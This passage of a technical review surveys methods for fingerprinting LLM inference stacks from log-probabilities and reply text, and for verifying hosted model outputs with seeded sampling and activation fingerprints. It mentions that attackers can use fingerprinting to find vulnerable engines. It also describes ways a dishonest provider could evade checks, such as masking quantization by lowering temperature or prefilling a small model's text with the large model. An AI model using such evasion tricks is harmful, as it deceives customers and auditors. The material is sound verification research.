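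The researchers queried the SGLang servers through the kind of interface a customer would use, but they launched the servers themselves and trained the classifier on the configurations they later tested. The 99.1 percent result is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on a commercial server with changing load or on a configuration missing from the training data. Such a classifier can only output classes it was trained on, so it would label an unfamiliar backend as whichever known one looked most similar.

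A verifier who only wants to identify one component can merge the classes that differ only in the others. When Zhang and colleagues merged the 16 SGLang classes into two, one for each GPU, accuracy was 98.5 percent. They did not report results for merging by attention backend, but that should also work, because the classifier rarely confused any of the 16 classes.

### When the classifier fails

Zhang and colleagues found no measurable difference between CUDA versions when they ran an image classifier on an RTX 8000, so those versions formed one equivalence class. They did not test FlashAttention-2 against FlashAttention-3 but expect the two to be hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues' measurements are consistent with that expectation.

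Batch size is a bigger practical problem. The log-probabilities changed so much with batch size that Zhang and colleagues recommend collecting separate training data for every common size. With ten batch sizes, the 16 SGLang classes would require 160 sets of data, or nearly 10 million tokens. The verifier would also have to work out which set to use without seeing the batch.

The method is weakest when the verifier can't run the provider's model. Zhang and colleagues examined this case by training on some language models and testing on others. The classes were four number formats, so chance accuracy was 25 percent.

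| Model left out of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.3% |
| Both of these Qwen models | 59.4% |

Even these figures may be too optimistic for an unknown model. Whenever a Qwen model was left out, at least one other Qwen2.5 model remained in the training set, and the classifier may have relied on their similarity. Phi-3.5-mini had no similar model in the training set, and the classifier's accuracy on it was below chance, with every FP16 and BF16 example misclassified. Cankaya also ranks number format as the easiest property to recognise, so an attention backend would probably be harder to identify on an unfamiliar model.

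### Access to log-probabilities in 2026

Most commercial endpoints don't return log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23 percent) returned log-probabilities. Fireworks AI and Microsoft's Azure gave 5 per token, xAI gave 8, and the other providers gave 20. Zhang and colleagues used 256 in several experiments, so a verifier that gets at most 20 would probably need more requests to reach the same accuracy.

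Access to the best-known proprietary models is uneven:

- **OpenAI:** *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a documented range of 0 to 20 alternatives per token. However, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page warns that support for such settings varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. In a developer forum thread from early 2026, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user got five alternatives from GPT-5.1 but a server error when asking GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for more than one. Another user later got 20 from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed.
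- **Google:** According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), the ordinary Gemini interface does not return log-probabilities, but Google's cloud platform Vertex AI does.
- **Anthropic:** In 2025, Anthropic listed the log-probability setting as ignored in its interface for software written for OpenAI's models.

Open-weight models are better suited to this kind of identification because a verifier can run them on reference systems. Chauvin and colleagues found endpoints that return log-probabilities for the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. *Echoes within the Reasoning* lists DeepSeek's own service as returning up to 20 alternative tokens, possibly with restrictions on reasoning models. Engines such as TensorRT-LLM can return log-probabilities if the provider turns the feature on.

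The log-probabilities returned by a live service also fluctuate. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks and saw each token's log-probability vary around an average. To compare two endpoints, or one endpoint at two times, they send the same prompt repeatedly and average each token's log-probability. They then take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. To judge whether this difference could be chance, they shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original.

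A verifier could use the same test to compare a provider with a reference system, but could not determine the cause of a significant difference from the test alone. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 probable changes, but could not distinguish new weights from new software or hardware. They counted only shifts with an average difference above 1.0. Switching TinyLlama between BF16 and FP16 moved a typical logit by about 0.026, so most of the flagged changes were probably much larger than those a change of attention backend would cause.

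## Identifying the implementation from text alone

Most commercial endpoints return only text, which rules out the log-probability methods. Wimbauer and colleagues identify the engine, the attention backend and the GPU from the text of the replies. They describe an attacker who knows the model and the system prompt, can send any prompt and read the reply, and has run reference systems in advance. A verifier could use the same method.

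### Four kinds of prompt

The method uses 6,950 prompts of four kinds. A server handles short questions, long documents and long replies through different stages of computation, and each stage can round differently.

Each of the 1,700 rare-token prompts contains an unusual string, such as a run of non-standard Unicode characters, within unrelated text. In one prompt, an identifier is followed by a passage about new species in the Amazon rainforest and then a request for the identifier. These prompts create near-ties between candidate tokens, so small deviations that build up during decoding can change the reply.

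The 5,000 yes/no questions, including the one about England and the 1966 World Cup, come from BoolQ, a public dataset. Each answer is a single token, so it depends almost entirely on prefill. Reasoning models such as Qwen3-4B are an exception because they generate reasoning text before they answer.

Each of the 150 long-context prompts hides a number among random words ("NUM=745"), and the model has to return it. Engines usually process a long prompt in successive chunks, which is called chunked prefill. Wimbauer and colleagues attribute any change in the returned number to chunked prefill, although ordinary attention also has more terms to add in a different order when the text is long.

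The 100 repetition prompts each ask the model to repeat a word or sentence 100 times, and the signal is the number of repetitions in the reply. Wimbauer and colleagues intend these prompts to make the engine reuse stored keys and values. However, prefix caching normally applies when a new prompt starts with the same text as an earlier one, and repetition within a single reply does not trigger it. The count probably depends more on the length of the reply, because a hundred repetitions of a sentence can take more than a thousand decode steps, and a small deviation at any step could make the model stop early.

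### From replies to a prediction

A scoring rule turns each reply into a number between 0 and 1. For rare-token and long-context prompts, the score is 1 if the reply contains the expected string and 0 if it doesn't. For yes/no questions, it is 1 if the reply starts with "yes". For repetition prompts, it is the share of the requested repetitions produced, so 87 out of 100 gives 0.87. The scores for all the prompts form one vector, which is the system's fingerprint. Scoring discards much of the text. For example, two systems that return different wrong identifiers both score 0.

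Three random forests then predict the engine, the attention backend and the GPU. A random forest is a set of decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. Each tree applies a series of tests to the vector, such as whether the reply to a certain prompt began with "yes", to reach a label. The forest returns the most common label among its trees.

Wimbauer and colleagues tested four engines, including LMDeploy, an open-source engine with its own attention backend, TurboMind. There were six backends in total, but most engines support only some of them:

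| Engine | Attention backends tested |
|---|---|
| vLLM | FlashAttention, FlashInfer, Triton attention |
| SGLang | FlashAttention, FlashInfer, Triton attention |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer, TensorRT-LLM's own backend |
| LMDeploy | PyTorch, TurboMind |

Each of these ten pairs ran on an H100, an A100 and an L4, which makes 30 systems. The models were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all in BF16.

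### Accuracy at different temperatures

At temperature zero, the classifiers identified the engine, backend and GPU perfectly for every model. Wimbauer and colleagues then removed unnecessary prompts and found that as few as 113 were enough. Identifying the engine took about 10 prompts, while identifying the backend and the GPU took close to 100. The remaining prompts were almost all yes/no questions for Llama-3.2, while those for Qwen2.5-7B included many rare-token and repetition prompts. Qwen3-4B's set had more long-context prompts than any other model's.

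Above temperature zero, the same system gives different replies to the same prompt. Wimbauer and colleagues therefore collected 768 replies per prompt for training and another 50 for each identification, and combined the resulting predictions by vote. The table gives the accuracy in percent at temperatures 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, in that order.

| Model | Engine | Attention backend | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
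| Llama-3.2-3B | 72, 62, 57 | 45, 37, 33 | 70, 50, 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93, 92, 88 | 99, 86, 60 | 98, 77, 70 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74, 75, 85 | 70, 49, 45 | 65, 49, 57 |
| Average | 80, 76, 76 | 71, 58, 46 | 78, 59, 58 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 17 | 33 |

The paper's introduction gives an accuracy of 76 to 80 percent at non-zero temperatures, which is the average for identifying the engine. The attention backend is much harder to identify, and accuracy depends heavily on the model.

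The World Cup question shows why differences between implementations are harder to detect at higher temperatures. The logit for "Yes" was 0.5 below the logit for "No" on SGLang with an A100, and 0.25 above it on TensorRT-LLM with an H100. At temperature zero, the first system therefore always answers "No" and the second always answers "Yes". If only these two tokens matter, the probability of "Yes" is 1/(1 + exp(−g/τ)), where g is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" and τ is the temperature. At temperature 0.3, the first system answers "Yes" 16 percent of the time and the second 70 percent. At 0.9, they do so 36 and 57 percent of the time, so many individual replies agree. Most differences are smaller than this one. Near a tie, a change of 0.05 in g changes the probability by about 4 percentage points at temperature 0.3 and by 1.4 points at 0.9.

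Identification also requires many requests in this setting. Collecting 50 replies to each of 113 prompts takes 5,650 requests, and the training data for 30 systems contain about 2.6 million replies. Accuracy stopped improving after 10 to 20 replies per prompt, so a verifier could omit more than half of the requests. Voting may be the reason for this limit, since more votes don't correct the result if most single predictions for a system are wrong in the same way. Averaging the replies to each prompt before classifying them might extract more information, so text may allow better results than the figures above.

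### Changed temperature and system prompt

The classifiers work badly if the verifier trains them at the wrong temperature. Wimbauer and colleagues trained classifiers at one of the three non-zero temperatures and tested them at another. Accuracy was 30 to 38 percent for the attention backend, 34 to 42 percent for the GPU, and 38 to 49 percent for the engine.

Temperature can change the replies more than the components do. In the World Cup example, raising the temperature alone from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the A100 system's share of "Yes" replies from 16 to 36 percent. An attacker can estimate an unknown temperature by sending one prompt repeatedly, and a customer who can set the temperature to zero avoids the problem.

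Different system prompts lowered accuracy much less. Wimbauer and colleagues tested three from a public collection, which told the model to act as a writing tutor, a travel guide or a personal trainer, and accuracy stayed at about 99.7 percent. They assume that the attacker has extracted the system prompt, so this result does not show that the attack works when the prompt is unknown.

### Stored replies and busy servers

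Perfect accuracy at temperature zero shows only that no two systems with different labels produced the same vector. As Wimbauer and colleagues explain, the task becomes retrieval, because each system always gives the same replies and the classifier has already seen them in training.

The engine is not the only source of the signal, because vLLM with FlashAttention and vLLM with FlashInfer on the same GPU must have differed on at least one prompt for the classifier to label both correctly. But with thousands of prompts, one accidental difference would be enough to tell them apart, and Wimbauer and colleagues do not report a repeat run of the same system as a control. The reruns in *Inference for Reasoning Models* changed 0.86 percent of replies. At that rate, about 60 of 6,950 replies would change, though most small changes in wording would not affect a score.

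The results at temperatures above zero are better evidence of a repeatable signal because the training and test replies were separate. For Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 0.3, the classifier identified the backend in 99 percent of test cases.

All these experiments kept each prompt at a fixed position in the batch, because batch size and position can affect the output. A customer of a busy server can't arrange this, since other users' requests change the batch. Thinking Machines' 1,000 requests at temperature zero produced 80 different replies for this reason. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* describes a test of five hosted models on eight tasks, in which accuracy varied by up to 15 percent across ten runs despite settings that should have been deterministic.

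Even a private server may give different outputs when the same prompts are run again. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model twelve times with greedy decoding and one request at a time. Its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, was the same every time with SGLang but had a standard deviation of 2.56 percentage points with vLLM. A verifier therefore can't rely on finding an exact match for a stored fingerprint.

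Of the tests by Wimbauer and colleagues, the one with an unfamiliar batch size, described earlier, comes closest to the conditions of a live server. Accuracy in identifying the backend was 77 percent with Qwen3-4B, 84 percent with Llama-3.2 and 97 percent with Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy for the engine was between 90 and 99 percent.

These results are good, since the classifier was not trained on replies from that batch size. But each run used one fixed batch size, whereas on a live server the batch size can change at every step. The test also leaves out the small batches of a lightly loaded server.

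### Systems missing from the list

Like the log-probability classifier, these classifiers always return a component from a fixed list. If a provider ran FlashAttention-4 on a B200, the method would still return one of its six backends and one of its three GPUs. A verifier might take the result as evidence against an honest provider.

Wimbauer and colleagues examined part of this problem by leaving one component out of training. For example, they trained on all the systems without an A100 and tested on those with one. The engine remained the easiest component to identify. This test measures whether the classifiers can still recognise the other components, since they can't name the missing one. A verifier could reject predictions on which the trees disagree, but Wimbauer and colleagues did not test this.

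Experience with a related task suggests that rejecting unknown systems is difficult. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) identify a model's configuration, meaning its exact weights and settings such as the system prompt, temperature and number format. They ask the model for a random sequence of two symbols or words, such as "car" and "sun". Models produce such sequences with biases that vary between configurations. The researchers convert the reply into zeros and ones and compute 57 statistics, many of which come from a standard test suite for random number generators. With 32 queries to the target, the method identified the right configuration from a list of 237 in 77 percent of cases.

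Richardeau and colleagues then left 10 percent of the configurations out of training and added a detector for unknown ones. The detector flagged 41 percent of the samples from unknown configurations, and 23 percent of its flags were correct. In 91 percent of cases, the classifier matched the unknown configuration to a known one that differed in a single attribute, such as the system prompt. Detection improved when the unknown configurations differed from every known one in at least two attributes.

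All these configurations ran in vLLM on A100s, so the study provides no direct evidence about attention backends, but the same problem probably affects them. A new version of FlashAttention may be closer to an older version than to anything else on the list, and a verifier would then get a wrong match with high confidence.

### What the engine reveals about the backend

The baseline for identifying the backend should be higher than the 17 percent expected from random guessing among six, because only 10 of the 24 possible pairs of engine and backend were available. A classifier that always predicted FlashInfer, which appears in three of the ten, would be right 30 percent of the time. One that identified the engine perfectly and then guessed among its available backends would be right 40 percent of the time.

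By this standard, some of the results above temperature zero contain little information about the backend. The average at temperature 0.9 is 46 percent, only slightly above 40 percent. The results for Llama-3.2 at temperatures 0.6 and 0.9 are below 40 percent, as are all the results for an unfamiliar temperature. The results for Qwen2.5-7B and for the unfamiliar batch size are well above 40 percent, so the classifier must have recognised more than the engine there.

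Identifying the backend may also help identify the GPU, and vice versa. By default, vLLM uses FlashAttention 3 on an H100 and FlashAttention 2 on an A100. If Wimbauer and colleagues kept these defaults, their single "FlashAttention" label covered both versions, and the difference between them could have helped to identify the GPU.

### Rounding or default settings

Engines also differ in their default settings, which can change the text much more than rounding does. Pape and colleagues compared five engines with the Transformers library on one H100. They used FP16, greedy decoding and a batch size of one, and applied the chat format themselves so that every engine should receive the same prompt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still scored very differently on GSM8K across the engines. The last two columns give the score after Pape and colleagues corrected one setting at a time.

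| Software | Original score | Without the extra start token | Without the repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.47% | – | – |
| vLLM | 78.32% | – | – |
| SGLang | 78.24% | – | – |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | – | – |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 78.24% | – |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 69.22% | 73.54% |

Ollama and LMDeploy had silently added a token that marks the start of a text. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. A value of 1.0 turns the penalty off.

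The 16.6-percentage-point spread is the gap between Transformers and Ollama. With LMDeploy's extra token removed, the other five scores are within 0.23 points of each other, or three questions out of 1,319. Pape and colleagues corrected Ollama's two settings separately. The gains add up to 19 points, more than the original gap, so the two effects probably overlap.

Similar scores can still come from different texts. Numerical differences also remained after these corrections. For example, turning off prefix caching raised the same model's GPQA score in Ollama by 3.54 points, or seven questions out of 198. Unlike the start token and the penalty, these numerical differences did not consistently raise or lower scores.

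Wimbauer and colleagues did not test Ollama, so the 16.6-point spread is not an estimate of the problem in their experiment. Pape and colleagues left out TensorRT-LLM because it conflicted with the other software. But differing defaults could affect the fingerprints. A repetition penalty directly affects the response to a prompt that asks for 100 repetitions, and it also makes it harder to copy a rare string from the prompt. A low token limit would cut the repetitions short. Wimbauer and colleagues report the temperature and say they used each model's default system prompt, but they do not report the repetition penalty or the token limit.

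*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) lists the defaults of several programs. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Transformers defaulted to a temperature of 0.7, a repetition penalty of 1.1 and a limit of 20 new tokens, while vLLM defaulted to a temperature of 1.0, no repetition penalty and a limit of 16 tokens. For Llama-3.2-1B, neither program applied a repetition penalty by default.

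Masoudian and colleagues also compared the programs under greedy decoding, where vLLM matched Transformers almost exactly for the Llama model and a Gemma model but not for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The repetition penalty is a more likely cause of the difference than vLLM's attention kernels, to which they attribute it. Of the three models, Transformers applied a penalty by default only to Qwen. The penalty also works under greedy decoding, and the settings they list for this test do not override it.

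When Masoudian and colleagues set the penalty to 1.1 in every program, the average difference for Qwen on factual questions fell by more than half and was no longer significant. This test also introduced sampling, and vLLM still differed significantly from Transformers in 12 of 33 comparisons across the three models, so the explanation is not certain. They estimate that about 39 percent of the variance they saw with default settings came from the software itself rather than from sampling or default parameters. That share includes differences in prompt handling and possibly the penalty, so it probably overstates the effect of rounding.

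Wimbauer and colleagues' results fit this explanation in some respects. Qwen2.5-7B was the easiest model to fingerprint above temperature zero, and fingerprinting it relied heavily on rare-token and repetition prompts, which a penalty would affect most. Llama-3.2 was the hardest, and fingerprinting it relied on yes/no questions. Sampling also obscured the engine less than any other component, as one would expect if engines differed in settings that shift probabilities a lot. But engine defaults can't explain the 99 percent accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B's backend, since knowing the engine perfectly would give only 40 percent.

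Besides rounding and request settings, engines can differ in how they break ties. When two logits are exactly equal, PyTorch picks the token with the lower ID, while Pape and colleagues found that LMDeploy's choice depends on which thread finishes first. Two engines can therefore produce different texts from identical logits, and ties are common at the points where BF16 replies diverge.

Prefix caching causes a different problem because it is a setting that changes replies by altering rounding. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, turning it on in vLLM changed 51.5 percent of Qwen3-8B's replies, 41.5 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's and 30 percent of Mistral-7B's, nearly as many as changing the backend. A classifier could therefore mistake a server with caching turned off for one with a different backend.

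An attacker looking for a vulnerable engine can use any of these differences. A verifier has to be more careful, because a provider can change the repetition penalty without changing engines, or imitate another engine by copying its defaults.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

Eighteen of the 30 systems already form a balanced experiment. They combine vLLM and SGLang with FlashAttention, FlashInfer and Triton attention on three GPUs. Within this group, the engine gives no information about the backend, and a random guess is right one time in three. A controlled comparison could use these systems as follows:

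1. Send token IDs instead of text, so that no engine can change the chat format or add a start token.
2. Set every decoding parameter explicitly, including the repetition penalty, the token limit and the stop tokens, and use the same rule for ties.
3. Use the same batch size, prefix-caching setting and chunk length everywhere.
4. Run each system several times, and use separate runs for training and testing.
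5. Train the backend classifier on vLLM and test it on SGLang, then do the reverse.

If the classifier still identified the backend after a change of engine, the signal would very likely come from the attention computation. If accuracy fell to one in three, the classifier would have learned patterns specific to particular combinations of engine and backend. Restoring each default setting in turn would then show how much that setting helps identify the engine.

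*Inference for Reasoning Models* covers part of this design. Switching from FlashAttention to FlashInfer changed many more replies than a rerun did. But the experiment used only vLLM, and Verma did not test whether a classifier could recognise either backend from new replies.

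## Checking a provider's outputs while tolerating numerical differences

A verifier who can run the model a provider claims to use can recompute the provider's outputs and check whether they deviate more than an honest implementation's would. The verifier does not have to identify an unknown system. Recomputing the outputs requires the model's weights, so this works for open-weight models and for companies that check their own servers.

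### Replay and calibration

The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's complete reply through the model in a single prefill pass. This gives the logits at every position, computed from the provider's own preceding tokens, so a mismatch at one token does not invalidate the comparison at the next. Generating a new reply and comparing it with the provider's would reveal little, because honest replies often diverge. Prefill is also much faster than decode. According to *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on a model trained with the help of untrusted computers, such a check can run up to 100 times as fast as the original generation.

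Some deviation remains even if both parties use the same GPU and software, because the provider decoded the tokens in batches and the verifier processes them all at once. *MarginGate* (2026) reports a similar effect in tests of five models on three tasks, where changing only the batch size changed between 0.32 and 1.27 percent of tokens, counting only positions before the texts had diverged.

The verifier therefore needs a tolerance, and usually calibrates one by running the claimed model on trusted systems, replaying the outputs, and setting a threshold that nearly all the outputs meet. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) applies this method to attention alone. A protected processor checks the attention results that a GPU returns, and accepts errors up to twice the largest seen in clean runs.

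*TAO* (2025) sets tolerances using both error percentiles measured on several devices and worst-case bounds derived from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. A correct result's error never exceeds these bounds, but they become too loose to be useful across a deep network, so TAO applies them only to individual operations. Measured thresholds are tighter, but their reliability depends on which honest systems were measured.

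### Token-DiFR

Providers usually sample tokens at random, so a token can differ from the verifier's for reasons unrelated to rounding. In *DiFR* (2025), Karvonen and colleagues remove this randomness by having both parties use the same random seed.

The Token-DiFR method relies on how vLLM samples tokens. After dividing the logits by the temperature, vLLM adds a random number to each and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, meaning each is −ln(−ln u) for a random u between 0 and 1, each token is picked with exactly its softmax probability. A verifier who knows the seed can generate the same random numbers and predict the token.

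Suppose two tokens, A and B, are nearly tied:

| | Token A | Token B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared noise | 0.10 | 0.11 | |
| Verifier's logits | 5.00 | 4.98 | |
| Verifier's totals | 5.10 | 5.09 | A |
| Provider's logits | 4.99 | 5.00 | |
| Provider's totals | 5.09 | 5.11 | B |

The score is the verifier's total for its own choice minus its total for the provider's token, here 5.10 − 5.09 = 0.01. The verifier can calculate it without the provider's logits. If both choose the same token, the score is zero. Rounding could easily explain a score of 0.01, while a score of 3 would mean that the provider's logits were very different from the verifier's or that the provider did not follow the seed.

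The score is infinite when the verifier's sampling settings would have excluded the provider's token. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap all scores at a high percentile of the scores from honest providers, such as the 99.9th, and average them over many tokens. The best cap depends on the fault, and a good choice can reduce the number of tokens needed to detect it by a factor of more than five.

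When a provider and verifier share a sampling seed, the provider has little freedom in choosing tokens. With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, honest providers chose the same token as the verifier about 99 percent of the time. When the provider used a different seed, the match rate fell to 76 percent for Llama and 79 percent for Qwen. The rate stayed this high because many positions have only one likely token.

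### How many tokens a check needs

Karvonen and colleagues used each of three models to generate replies of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts, then replayed the replies in vLLM on an H200 in BF16. They introduced one fault at a time, such as compressing the weights to 4 bits or storing the KV cache in FP8. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model and the hardest of the three. Each number is an AUC, the probability that a random faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

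| Tokens | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1, not 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.922 | 0.556 |
| 1,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.979 | 0.624 |
| 3,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.998 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.769 |

The 4-bit model is detectable within 300 tokens, while detecting an FP8 cache typically takes 1,000 to 5,000. Small faults take many tokens to detect because most tokens still match, as 96 percent did with an FP8 cache.

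A verifier who wants to avoid false accusations needs more tokens than these values suggest. Karvonen and colleagues also calculated values using only thresholds with at most 1 percent false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 still means chance performance. The result was 0.977 for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens, but only 0.718 for an FP8 cache at 1,000 tokens.

Token-DiFR barely detected the small temperature change, because dividing the logits by 1.1 rarely changes which token is selected when the sampling noise stays the same. The average cross-entropy of the provider's tokens under the verifier's model detects the change better, because it rises when the provider samples less likely tokens. Cross-entropy doesn't require a seed, but it needs about five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect faults like quantization.

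Cross-entropy is also easy to manipulate. Honest Qwen3-8B had an average cross-entropy of 0.38, and its 4-bit version had 0.40. A provider could hide the difference by lowering the 4-bit model's temperature to 0.89, which reduced its average to 0.37. The same change raised its Token-DiFR score from 0.05 to 0.06, while honest systems scored practically zero.

Rare faults are easier to detect with a different average of the scores. In one test, the sampler picked randomly between the top two tokens 1 percent of the time and worked normally otherwise. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this bug was not detectable from the usual average score. Setting all but the highest 0.01 percent of scores to zero before averaging made it perfectly detectable with 10,000 tokens. Since the scores take little compute to calculate, a verifier can monitor several such averages at once.

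The main practical obstacle is that a provider has to accept seeds and reveal how it samples. At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so a verifier can check any open-weight model without the provider's help, although a dishonest provider could behave honestly only at that setting. A later version of the *DiFR* abstract adds that stored seeds would let a verifier check any logged request later.

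### Activation fingerprints

Comparing tokens is a coarse check, because the same token can come from quite different logits. A provider can give more evidence by sending an activation fingerprint, which is a compressed record of the model's internal values.

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, use the vector that the last layer produces. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,096 components and takes up 8,192 bytes per token, too much to send for every token. TOPLOC works as follows:

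1. Once every 32 tokens, the provider selects the 128 components with the largest absolute values.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, each consisting of a component's position and its value. It uses whole-number arithmetic with remainders, so the encoding itself adds no rounding errors.
3. It sends the 128 coefficients and one extra number, 258 bytes in all, or about 8 bytes per token.
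4. The verifier replays the text, selects its own 128 largest components, and looks up the provider's values by evaluating the polynomial at their positions.
5. The verifier rejects the reply if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, it compares the remaining digits, and it also rejects the reply if these differ by more than 10 units on average or if the median difference exceeds 8.

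Rounding affects large components less than small ones, which often result from two large numbers nearly cancelling. At the 2,048th token of 2,000 replies, the exponents matched for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest components, compared with 91.5 percent of all 4,096.

Ong and colleagues also generated text with one attention implementation in the Transformers library and checked it with another. The table shows the largest number of mismatched exponents, out of 128, in any fingerprint.

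| Generated with | Checked with FlashAttention-2 | Checked with SDPA | Checked with FlexAttention |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | 28 | 16 | 28 |
| SDPA | 18 | 14 | 17 |
| FlexAttention | 16 | 16 | 12 |

Every combination passed. The highest count was 28 mismatches, which occurred both when FlashAttention-2 checked its own output and when FlexAttention did. Changing the implementation added no clear deviation beyond the difference between decode and prefill, although a maximum depends on a single fingerprint and is not a precise measure. Tests with an A100, one RTX 4090 and two RTX 4090s produced at most 20 mismatches. A provider can therefore switch between these implementations without failing the check, and the verifier can't tell from the result which one the provider used.

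A hidden instruction to praise tacos caused at least 67 mismatches, and substituting a different model caused at least 125, both far outside the tolerance. Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives, but they chose the thresholds after analysing these same measurements, so the error rate on new systems could be higher. They also found only a small margin between FP8 and BF16 inference, and write that distinguishing them may require the provider and verifier to use the same device setup and attention implementation.

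Karvonen and colleagues use a simpler fingerprint, Activation-DiFR. Both parties use a shared seed to generate a random matrix P with k orthogonal rows, where k is much smaller than the length of the activation vector. The provider sends the k numbers f = Pa, where a is its activation vector. The verifier computes the same projection of its own vector and measures the distance between the two results.

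For example, let the provider's vector be (1.0, 2.0, −1.0, 0.5), the verifier's (1.1, 1.9, −0.8, 0.5), and the only row of P (½, ½, ½, ½). The provider sends 1.25 and the verifier computes 1.35, so the projected distance is 0.10, while the full vectors are 0.24 apart. If k is large enough, the projection shortens all distances by roughly the same factor (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so large deviations remain larger than small ones.

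On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from 2 tokens with an AUC of 0.9997. It needed about 16 tokens to detect an FP8 cache, while Token-DiFR needed thousands. The next table shows how many bytes per token each fingerprint needed to detect an FP8 cache with an AUC of 0.999 and at most 1 percent false alarms, when the verifier judged 32 tokens at a time.

| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
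|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, both on H200 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, both on H200 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, provider on A100, verifier on H200 | 7.25 | 32 |

When the verifier used a different GPU from the provider's, the fingerprint for the Qwen model needed about 26 times as much data with Activation-DiFR and 57 times as much with TOPLOC. The extra data only compensates for numerical differences that occur even when the provider is honest.

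Both fingerprints show that someone ran the right model on the text, but not that this model chose the tokens. A provider could generate the reply with a small model and then run the large one over it once to get valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost as much as honest inference, but that seems too optimistic because the large model would need only a prefill pass, which is much cheaper than decoding. They recommend combining Activation-DiFR with Token-DiFR, which also checks the sampling.

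### Which implementations count as honest

A tolerance depends on which systems the verifier accepts as honest. Karvonen and colleagues used vLLM on one or four H200s and on one or four A100s, and Hugging Face's Transformers library on an H200. All of them ran the same BF16 weights, and Transformers used a copy of vLLM's sampling procedure, so that only the computation of the logits differed. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, all five systems gave almost the same scores. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they did not:

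| System that generated the text | Same token as verifier | Mean score | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, one H200 (same as verifier) | 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| vLLM, four H200s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| vLLM, four A100s | 98% | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| vLLM, one A100 | 97% | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Transformers, one H200 | 95% | 0.06 | 2.26 |
| *Fault:* FP8 cache | 96% | 0.02 | 0.52 |
| *Fault:* 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 | 1.35 |

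In the table, the scores from Transformers are about four times as high as those from an FP8 cache, and higher than those from 4-bit weights, so an honest provider that used Transformers could look worse than one that had secretly compressed its model. Karvonen and colleagues describe the Transformers and FP8 scores as being of the same order. They considered a deviation of this size too large to accept as noise and left Transformers out of their main honest pool. The false-alarm rates they report for this model therefore apply to providers that use vLLM.

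The cause is unclear. Moving from vLLM to Transformers can change the attention backend, but it also changes the expert layers and most other kernels. The expert layers are a plausible cause, because the 8-billion-parameter models, which have none, showed no such gap. Fireworks AI also traced a similar discrepancy in a related Qwen model to the way Transformers rounds the experts' results. The single A100 deviated more than four A100s did, so the GPU generation alone can't be the reason. vLLM may have chosen a different kernel for the single A100.

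The scores measure distance from the verifier's own implementation, not accuracy. If the verifier had used Transformers as the reference, vLLM would have been the outlier. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes measuring errors from an ideal full-precision run instead, assuming that purely numerical error has a stable and predictable distribution. This would avoid favouring one implementation, but honest implementations could still have quite different errors, and the Qwen3-30B-A3B results suggest they sometimes do.

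Widening the pool of honest systems hides small faults. Suppose a verifier flags any provider whose mean score is above that of every honest system in the pool. If the pool contains only the matching H200, the threshold is close to zero, and a provider using an FP8 cache, which scores 0.02, is flagged. Adding Transformers to the pool raises the threshold to 0.06, so both the FP8 cache and the 4-bit weights pass.

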